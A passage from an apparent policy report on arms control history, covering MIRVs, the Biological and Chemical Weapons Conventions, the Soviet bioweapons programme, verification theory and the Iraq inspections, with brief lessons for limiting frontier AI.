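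Kissinger's forecast about numbers may still have been sound. At that rate, the Soviets would have needed more than four years to close a gap of 2,200 warheads, even if the United States had added none. But a lead in numbers did little to protect American missiles in their silos. Kissinger later recalled in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that those missiles would be at risk by the early 1980s if the Soviets put MIRVs on all their land-based missiles.

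Kissinger began to seek limits on MIRVs in 1973, when the United States had little left to trade. In March he told a colleague that equally good Soviet MIRVs would create "a first strike world again". In May he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own, and Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". At Vladivostok in November 1974 the two sides agreed that each could have 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, a ceiling too high to prevent a large build-up. According to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*, the two countries added 12,000 warheads in the decade after SALT I.

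Days after that meeting, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought more in 1969 and 1970 about what "a MIRVed world" would mean. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs.

### Did American leaders overrate their lead?

A common lesson drawn from these cases is that leaders refuse limits because they overestimate how long their advantage will last. They did overestimate it in 1946. From November 1945, Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. Bush and his colleague James Conant had been much closer in September 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

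Truman believed Groves, who had access to secrets his critics lacked. Groves thought the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's good uranium, and few people could challenge him because the effort was secret. He also considered Soviet industry too backward for a project like the American one, although by one estimate the Soviet Union's annual economic output was about 14 times that project's entire cost.

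The mistaken forecast made refusal easier, but it probably did not decide the outcome. An accurate one would not have changed Stalin's mind. The United States also wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe after shrinking its own, and many officials expected to stay ahead even once the Soviets had a bomb. With a better forecast, Washington might have offered better terms or just built bombs faster.

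Overconfidence explains less of the decision on MIRVs. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time, Kissinger gave three reasons for going ahead with them, and only the third was a misjudgement about the lead. MIRVs were the only funded new offensive weapon that could counter the Soviet missile build-up, the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban, and officials doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones.

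The records from the time also contain many warnings. By June 1969 the CIA had seen the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme, which Kissinger described as a "massive problem" for his effort to prevent a ban. Krepon reports that on 13 July 1970 Kissinger himself warned Nixon in a memo that American land-based missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets followed. This is probably the memo in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* on which Nixon wrote "a very thoughtful paper" and suggested that very few people should see it.

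In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon concludes that every important participant knew what would happen. Kieninger thinks Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviets would move. Both can be right, since Nixon and Kissinger could have expected the Soviets to catch up but misjudged when.

A stronger explanation is that the United States led in warheads but was falling behind in missiles. Soviet land-based missiles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the SALT I negotiations, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, while the American total had not grown since 1967. Congress was reluctant to pay for more missiles, and Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, later called MIRVs the only feasible response. Banning MIRVs without stopping the Soviet build-up would have ended the American lead in warheads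 while leaving the Soviet lead in missiles.

Nixon would also have had to overrule the Pentagon. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of SALT I and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and tight limits on missile defence and then persuaded Moscow to agree.

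The timing of the disadvantages may also have mattered. The arms control agency expected the Soviet Union to be able to put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978, when Nixon would be out of office even if he served two full terms. The advantages of MIRVs would come much sooner. A government ahead in AI could likewise predict correctly how long its lead would last and still prefer to use it in the meantime.

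## The Biological Weapons Convention: why the United States gave up the weapons and the Soviet Union did not

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. It would also dispose of its stocks and do only defensive research. Nixon gave up this whole class of weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return, at a time when he was refusing to limit multiple-warhead missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned the weapons for every member. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

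### A weapon Washington thought it could spare

The American arsenal was small. The National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the US Offensive Biological Weapons Program* lists two lethal agents, the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, as well as three agents meant to sicken people temporarily and two fungi that attack crops. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a declassified review that informed Nixon's decision, counted only eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles equipped to carry the agents. The whole programme cost $36.4 million a year.

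In October 1969 Nixon's National Security Council staff concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility", because their effects were hard to predict and harder to confine. They were also poorly suited to retaliation, because the United States might take a long time to notice an attack and its own agents would then need more time to infect anyone. In an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep only defensive research.

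Nuclear weapons already provided a deterrent. In *Iraqi Germs Cannot Be Ignored*, a 1995 newspaper column, Safire recalled drafting the renunciation for Nixon, who told him, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Safire wrote this a quarter of a century later, but his account agrees with the documents. One argument the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed against keeping lethal agents was that the country did not appear to need them to deter a biological attack.

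Another possible reason was fear of what weaker states might do. The group noted that a country with even a limited modern industry could acquire crude biological weapons cheaply. Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, argued in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* that the leading power's behaviour could have a "possibly decisive effect" on whether others turned to such weapons. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reports that Meselson gave Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited use.

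Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests a more cynical motive. Secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, so Nixon may have been trying to mislead poorer countries when he implied that the weapons were not worth having. The declassified reviews support this motive less than the others, since they treat the ease of making the weapons mostly as background. But it is compatible with the advisers' low opinion of the weapons, because a weapon that can kill a great many people may still add little to the military power of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, while adding a lot to that of a country with none.

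Nixon also faced pressure at home. Wampler reports that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the chemical and biological programmes, while the Vietnam War was making the public more hostile to them. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wanted extensive publicity for any renunciation to counter a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

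But much of the criticism concerned chemicals, including tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and accidents with chemical agents at home, and Nixon gave up much less on chemical weapons. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded his decisions, the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons, but it would keep them to deter others. The restriction did not apply to tear gas or herbicides.

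| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of effect | Only after an incubation period | Rapid for most agents |
| American stocks in 1969 | Small | About 30,000 tons |
| Yearly cost | $36.4 million | $172 million proposed for 1970, including tear gas, herbicides and protective equipment |
| Nixon's decision | No use, and defensive research only | No first use, but keep stocks as a deterrent |

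Nixon faced much the same critics over biological weapons and multiple-warhead missiles. He kept the missiles, which he valued, and gave up the biological weapons, which his advisers considered nearly useless. Public pressure may explain why he acted in 1969, but it does not explain why he gave up one and kept the other. The renunciation is therefore good evidence that a leading state will give up a weapon it doesn't think decisive, even without a promise from its rival, but not that it would give up one it valued.

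### What the treaty forbids, and how members can complain

Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in July 1969. American reviewers thought the draft was seriously flawed because it provided no on-site inspections and the United States could not detect violations on its own. They also feared that accepting one unverifiable promise would make it harder to refuse others. But they reasoned that once the United States had limited itself to research, the treaty would make it no less safe, because if the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would face the same weapons it would have faced without a treaty. Nixon (1969) publicly endorsed the draft's aims and said he would seek to clarify its safeguards.

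The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but accepted a separate biological treaty in 1971. Several non-aligned countries wanted strict verification. Suresh's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* explains that the Soviets feared inspectors would be American spies, while the Americans feared that a secret Soviet programme would go undetected and resisted limits on their own defensive research. The negotiators left inspections out. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975.

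Members promise never to develop, make, store or otherwise obtain biological agents or toxins unless the type and amount make sense for a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from attack. Giordano notes in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) that this test of purpose has helped the treaty survive decades of scientific progress, because it covers agents nobody had thought of in 1972. The treaty also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

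The same test makes violations hard to prove. A laboratory may legally grow anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, and the treaty does not specify how much is too much. American reviewers had noticed in 1969 that the British draft did not define how much production or testing a purely defensive programme could involve. That draft would have banned research aimed at producing agents for hostile purposes. The final treaty's main prohibition does not mention research, so a government can study a dangerous agent and say the work is defensive.

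A member of the convention that suspects a violation can consult the other state under Article V, either directly or through an international meeting. Under Article VI it can also complain to the UN Security Council, and members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But each of the Council's five permanent members, which in 1975 included both superpowers, can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct. The convention therefore gave violators with a permanent seat more protection than Bernard Baruch had been willing to accept in 1946, when he demanded that no permanent member be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

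### The programme behind the signature

By the late 1960s Soviet military leaders, like Nixon's advisers, thought biological weapons mattered less now that their country had a strong nuclear force. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, credits the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov with changing their minds. Ovchinnikov, who was well connected in the Kremlin, argued in an influential paper that the Soviet Union should use the latest biotechnology to make weapons. Smithson has visited 16 former Soviet weapons sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the programme's scientists.

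In 1971, the year Moscow agreed to a separate biological treaty, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers secretly ordered a modern weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty as one of its three official sponsors, and the Council of Ministers created a secret committee of officials and scientists to supervise the weapons work. A second decree in 1973 founded Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation, to carry out the committee's decisions. In 1975, the year the treaty took effect, the committee approved a plan to use genetic engineering to make pathogens more effective weapons.

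A defence ministry directorate funded and supervised Biopreparat and supplied most of its staff, although it formally belonged to the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries. Many Biopreparat sites also made medicines or veterinary products, some for export, so a visitor would have found a plausible peaceful purpose for much of the equipment.

Smithson estimates that the whole programme had 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. About 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the defence ministry's directorate and 10,000 on weapons against crops and livestock. These figures rest partly on the account of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, who later left for the United States, and outsiders have never been able to check them all against Soviet records. Even if the programme was half that size, the Soviet Union was still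 making a very large effort to develop weapons it had promised not to make.

The Soviet government kept its biological weapons programme secret by limiting what each person knew. Many recruits thought they were taking ordinary research jobs. Officials told those they trusted more that the work was a defence against an aggressive American programme, and told only those at the next level that it was offensive. Few people knew everything that went on even in their own institute. The KGB, the Soviet security service, guarded the sites and spied on the staff, who had no free press or independent parliament to turn to.

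### Did Moscow believe the Americans were cheating?

Soviet officials told their scientists that the United States still had an offensive programme. Alibek recalled believing this until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. But the claim also gave officials a way to persuade reluctant scientists to keep working, so it is weak evidence of what the leadership thought.

Soviet leaders had some grounds for suspicion. Nixon's memorandum allowed research into offensive uses of germs where planning a defence required it, and much of that research stayed secret. The CIA also kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in breach of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. But a Senate committee exposed the CIA's stock in 1975, four years after the Soviet decree, so the discovery could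 have strengthened Soviet suspicions but did not start the programme.

American intelligence may have deliberately encouraged the Soviet belief that the United States had a secret biological programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, has described how double agents, including a general in Soviet military intelligence named Dmitri Polyakov, passed Moscow false reports of one. Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, at about the time such reports reached them. If Garthoff is right, one part of the American government was undermining a renunciation that another part wanted the world to believe. The timing suggests that the reports explain the expansion of 1973 better than the decision of 1971.

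The Soviets had other motives that did not depend on believing the Americans were cheating. Yuri Kalinin, who ran Biopreparat, saw biological weapons as a surprise advantage that cost very little compared with other arms. If the Americans had really stopped, the surprise would be greater. A unilateral renunciation can therefore reassure a rival or tempt it, and Nixon had no way to ensure that it reassured Moscow.

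### Tracing the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. In March 1980 they asked the Soviet government for an explanation under the Convention, and it again blamed contaminated meat.

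In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak presented the Soviet account in the United States. They described 96 patients and said that 79 had fallen ill from eating infected meat, 17 had been infected through the skin, and 64 had died. Meselson and several other independent experts thought the account was plausible but needed more evidence. They could not collect any in Sverdlovsk until after the Soviet Union collapsed, when they visited in June 1992 and August 1993.

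For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the cases without most of the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They started with a list of 68 dead whose families the Russian government had compensated. They checked the names against gravestones, pathologists' notes and hospital lists, and interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. With 11 survivors, they had 77 cases.

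The researchers then asked where each person had been during the day in the first week of April. They could map 66 of the patients, including some survivors, and 60 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages. A plume of spores carried by the wind could have produced this pattern, but contaminated meat was unlikely to have done so.

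Five army reservists made it possible to date the release. They lived and worked outside the strip but attended daytime classes at an army base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the city's airport records show the wind blowing along the line of cases only on 2 April, from about four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, it blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of reports. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the leak to workers removing a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replacing it.

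The death toll is less certain than the cause. Meselson and colleagues thought the compensation list might include most or all of the dead, while some witnesses put the toll at about 105. The study's map proved that the spores came from a military site, Compound 19, and that the government had lied about it, but the study could not show by itself that the site had broken the treaty. Officials there told Russian reporters that they had been developing a better vaccine, which would have been legal. Proof of the site's purpose had to come from people who knew the programme.

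### Defectors, an admission and visits that stopped

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty came into force. He was the first senior insider to reach the West, and he told British intelligence that his institute was one part of a large weapons programme. Alibek followed in 1992 and could describe much more of the programme, because he was one of the few people with access to information about all of it.

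Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately in 1990. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, denied having an offensive programme, although Smithson reports that in 1987 he had approved a five-year plan for it worth about a billion dollars. British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team toured American sites at the end of that year.

Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's president in 1991, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In April 1992 he banned further offensive work, and in May a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the deaths. Russia also acknowledged in a declaration to other treaty members that the offensive programme had continued until March 1992. But the head of Yeltsin's own committee on biological and chemical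 disarmament soon expressed doubt that the Sverdlovsk infection had come from the military site.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on what became known as the trilateral process. Each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, and visits to military sites would follow. Experts from all three countries visited sites in 1993 and 1994, including private companies in the West, so Russia could also look for an American programme. The three governments then failed to agree on rules for military sites, and the process had lapsed by about 1996. Russia's main military biological institutes, including Compound 19, have never opened to foreign inspectors.

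Since the visits failed, other countries have had to judge from outside whether Yeltsin's ban took effect at the defence ministry's own institutes. Staff of Biopreparat, the civilian half of the programme, talked once the Soviet Union fell, but the ministry's institutes passed from the Soviet state to the Russian one with the secrecy around them largely intact.

### What discovery cost Moscow

The Soviet Union faced very few consequences for one of the largest known violations of an arms control treaty. The United States never took the Sverdlovsk case to the Security Council, where Moscow could have vetoed an investigation. After Pasechnik's defection, the British and American governments kept what they had learned largely out of public view. They wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and cuts to nuclear and conventional forces, and in July 1991 the United States signed START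 I with him. In the 1990s Western governments paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research, partly to stop them from selling their skills elsewhere.

These decisions were reasonable, because a government that discovers cheating has other interests to pursue with the violator. In 1990, ending the Cold War mattered more to the West than punishing the Soviet Union for its germ programme. But a state considering cheating can expect its rivals to reason the same way. Violating the treaty in return, the most basic response, would also have been no use to the United States, which had given up biological weapons because it did not want them.

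The State Department judged in 2005 that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons programme, then for about a decade said only that Russia had not satisfactorily shown that the Soviet programme had ended. Since 2021 it has again assessed that Russia has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty. Russia denies this. The public versions of the department's reports contain little of the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether its judgement changed because of new Russian activity, new intelligence or a different standard of proof.

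Members have seldom used the treaty's formal complaint procedures and have never settled a dispute with them. In 1997 Cuba requested a consultative meeting over its claim that an American aircraft had released a crop-eating insect over the island, but the meeting reached no firm conclusion. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. A consultative meeting again ended without agreement, and Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council under the treaty. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained.

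That vote showed that the Council had no inspectors of its own and no agreed way of establishing facts, so its members could only divide according to which government they believed. This weakness is separate from the veto, since two votes would not have been enough even without it. A true accusation would meet much the same obstacles as a false one.

### Did the treaty fail?

The treaty can be called a failure because it did not stop the Soviet Union, the violator that mattered most. Its procedures did not uncover or punish the Soviet programme. An accident gave the first strong public clue, and defectors supplied most of the other evidence. Some of this was predictable, since the American reviewers had warned in 1969 that they could not detect violations unaided. Iraq, which had signed the treaty in 1972, also built biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would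 have added monitoring.

Nuclear deterrence did not prevent the cheating. It could discourage Moscow from using biological weapons against the United States, but nobody would have started a nuclear war to stop Moscow from producing them. Deterrence did limit the damage. American nuclear forces would have survived a biological attack, so the Soviet programme could not have given Moscow a decisive advantage. Soviet leaders also couldn't use a secret arsenal to threaten anyone without admitting that they had it. They had little to gain from cheating, but it was enough reason to cheat because the punishment they expected was even smaller.

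Other writers count the treaty as a success. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025) credits it with building a global consensus against turning biology into a weapon, and notes that Kiribati became its 189th member in May 2025. Recent American reports name only Russia and North Korea as having offensive programmes. The United States has never rebuilt its arsenal, even after defectors revealed how extensively the Soviet Union had cheated. Either the norm had some strength, or the United States still had no use for the weapons.

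Those two explanations are hard to separate. Most members never had biological weapons and may never have wanted them, so wide membership is poor evidence of restraint. Egypt, Israel and Syria have stayed outside the treaty, and governments in their region might see more use for such weapons. But a general ban makes it harder for any government to start a programme openly, recruit scientists for it or buy what it needs from abroad. Even the Soviet Union had to hide its programme from most of its scientists, which must have slowed the work.

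The treaty probably had little effect on what either superpower did. Nixon had given up the weapons more than two years before it opened for signature, and the Soviet leadership had ordered its new programme the year before it opened. Its main effect was on countries with weaker motives than the Soviet Union's to have the weapons, and a legal ban and the leading power's example may have been enough to dissuade them. A limit on frontier AI would have to bind the states with the strongest motives to cheat, and those states could gain far more from AI than Soviet leaders could expect from biological weapons.

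## Why inspection is hard to accept: biological weapons, chemical weapons and Iraq

The Biological Weapons Convention gave outsiders no right to inspect Soviet laboratories, partly because of the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman use a model of two rivals facing this trade-off to identify when the rivals can manage without inspectors, when they need them, and when no amount of inspection will satisfy both.

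### A deal without inspectors

In the model, state B could arm in secret and state A wants to prevent it. They divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, and A offers B a larger share if B does not arm. If A catches B cheating, it withdraws the offer and they return to arming or fighting. Even without inspectors, A has spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A deal that relies on these alone is possible only if

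δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(WnB − VpB)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The discount factor: how much a payoff next period is worth now |
| λ | The chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon |
| τc | The chance that A detects an unsuccessful attempt when B admits no inspectors |
| k | The cost to B of one period of secret work |
| S | What the deal saves: the total value at stake, minus what A and B would get between them if it collapsed |
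| WnB | What B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapon |
| VpB | What B gets if A catches it and punishes it |

The right side is B's expected gain from one period of cheating, and the left side is what B puts at risk. S is the largest reward A could give B for complying. B loses it if A detects the attempt, or if the weapon works, since A then finds out anyway.

The more B would gain from arming, the higher WnB is and the better A has to be at detecting cheating. Suppose the disputed good is worth 1 a period, or 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. Secret work costs B 0.1 a period and has a one-in-ten chance of success, and B gets 3 if the deal collapses. Without a deal, B would keep trying until it succeeded, at an average discounted cost of about 0.53, which the deal saves. An 8% chance of detection is enough to deter B if it would expect 5 from a conflict once it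 had the weapon, but A needs a 50% chance if B would expect 7.

Battleships met this condition between the world wars. They took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could follow the work, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited them without inspectors. The same powers failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers.

### What inspectors reveal

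If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can admit inspectors, which raises the chance of detection from τc to a higher value, τo. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however large the prize. If detection were certain, A could respond to cheating as quickly as it would to open arming without a deal. But Coe and Vaynman assume that secret work rarely succeeds within one period. If B could break out almost at once, A might detect the attempt and still respond too late.

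Real inspectors learn more than that, so a deal that relies on them must also meet a security requirement:

1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here WoA is what A could expect from a conflict after its inspectors had seen B's sites, and VcB is what B gets without a deal after shutting them out. A can walk away by exploiting what it has learned, and B by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The deal has to be worth enough to keep both from walking away. In the example, with WnB at 7, the deal fails once WoA exceeds about 6.7. If A could have expected 5 from a conflict before the inspections, the deal can hold only if they raise that figure by no more than about 1.7.

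How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is nearby. Checking a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs requires visits to a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into weapons could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspectors learn. In the talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty, the United States first demanded access to almost any missile site, then realised it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed inspecting a single Soviet plant with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

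A state may also refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove in their appendix that state B keeps inspectors out when there is no deal, even though everyone already knows it is arming. B has no secret programme to hide, but inspection could hurt its chances in a conflict. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a state is hiding a forbidden weapon.

### Weapons that look like civilian technology

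Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors are likely to see.

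| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and combat aircraft: agreement with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material and chemical weapons: intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | Modern biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

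Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors need close access. But nuclear plants tend to be separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else.

A technology can also change category. Negotiations to freeze the number of missiles failed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, space rockets had become larger, and the superpowers could limit missiles without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between space rockets and missiles. Both changes happened over the same few years, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

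Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology has many uses and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count as support for their theory because it has no working verification. This is reasonable, but the theory would have fitted either no treaty or a treaty without inspections, so the later attempt to add inspections to the convention is a better test.

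### The biological protocol

A group of government experts known as VEREX studied possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993. From 1995 an Ad Hoc Group of the convention's members negotiated a binding protocol. The 2001 draft would have required members to declare their biodefence laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new international organisation would have visited some of these sites, and any member could have asked it to investigate a suspected violation.

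On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would not help to catch violators, would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk, and could weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

The American government did have secrets to protect. Six weeks later the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant from commercially available equipment to see how easily someone could do it. Officials described both projects as defensive, but inspectors might have disagreed. The germ plant also supported Mahley's point that a violator could hide such a facility.

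The United States, which led in the technology and refused to be inspected, also had the largest biotechnology industry in the world, so it had more to lose from visits than most members did. Bijl, Cürük and Ding note in *The INTENT Framework* that fears of espionage and of making national biotech companies less competitive still stand in the way of inspections.

The trade-off may be only part of the explanation. The administration of George W. Bush distrusted arms control in general and announced that December that it would leave the ABM Treaty. Several other governments disliked parts of the draft, especially those on export controls, so it might have failed even with American support. But the chief objections came from the two problems that Vaynman and Volpe predict for biotechnology.

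Negotiations on verification largely stopped until 2022, when members created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance, transparency and access to peaceful technology. By its seventh session, in December 2025, it had only draft reports, which recommended another working group on compliance and verification, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August 2026 delegates made progress on a body to review new science but remained divided over export controls. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates at the opening of the last scheduled session, on 7 December 2026, that the convention still had no means of verifying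 compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group is due to send its recommendations to a conference of members in 2027.

In September 2025, President Trump surprised the other members by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning* notes that the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Trump gave almost no detail, but Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the other members to use the opportunity instead of criticizing the proposal in detail.

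One possible version would need no inspectors. Software could compare members' annual reports with scientific papers, patents, budgets and equipment purchases, and flag anything odd for a human analyst. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the aim would be to raise τc without raising WoA, which makes the approach politically attractive. But it would work best on countries that already publish a lot. The Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that 74 of the 113 members that submitted reports kept them restricted, so a system trained on public data would have little information on most countries and would scrutinise the open ones. A government could also keep a secret programme out of the papers, patents and budgets being checked.

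### Why chemical inspections were acceptable

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons. Unlike the biological treaty, it has a permanent body of inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They watch members destroy their stocks and regularly visit civilian plants that make or use chemicals of concern.

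Chemistry is at least as widespread in civilian industry as biotechnology, and a plant that makes pesticides has much of the equipment needed for nerve agents. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted inspections for chemical weapons because these weapons had a small role in armed forces, so inspectors would learn little about other military capabilities. But they also describe biological weapons as confined to a few specialised units. The degree of military integration therefore cannot easily explain why only the chemical weapons treaty got inspectors.

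The difference in quantities is a better explanation. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to affect a battle, along with specific ingredients, large stores and special munitions. A biological programme can grow its weapon from a tiny sample, then clean the equipment and return it to legal work. Inspectors can therefore search a chemical plant less thoroughly and still find a militarily important violation.

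The two largest owners were also in similar positions. Russia eventually declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000. Each could eliminate the other's arsenal by giving up its own, which was ageing and expensive to store, and each still had nuclear weapons. Neither had much to gain from cheating, so even imperfect inspections could deter it.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention limited what inspectors could see. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of almost any site at short notice, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. By 1991 the United States wanted more protection for its own sensitive sites. Chemical companies supported the treaty but, as Vaynman and Volpe report, pressed for inspection rules that would protect their trade secrets. Under the final text, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious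 site, but the host may take up to 108 hours to let inspectors in and can cover unrelated equipment. American law goes further by allowing the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

The OPCW confirmed in July 2023 that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. This was one of the largest verified acts of disarmament, but inspectors could confirm only the destruction of declared stocks.

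Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb it for killing hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin. Other countries had removed or destroyed the declared chemicals by 2014. Syrian aircraft used sarin again in April 2017, in an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the government, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018, but the treaty's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

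Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stocks in 2017. In March 2018 attackers used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in England. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories that it linked to this attack and to the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in 2024. Russia denies responsibility for both. An assassin needs only a tiny amount of poison, which routine factory inspections are very unlikely to find. The inspection system was designed to prevent large arsenals, and it has been much better at that than at preventing poisonings like these.

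### Iraq, where inspectors came with a victorious army behind them

In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council then required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles under international inspection. Iraq had little choice but to accept, and economic sanctions were to stay in place until it complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest.

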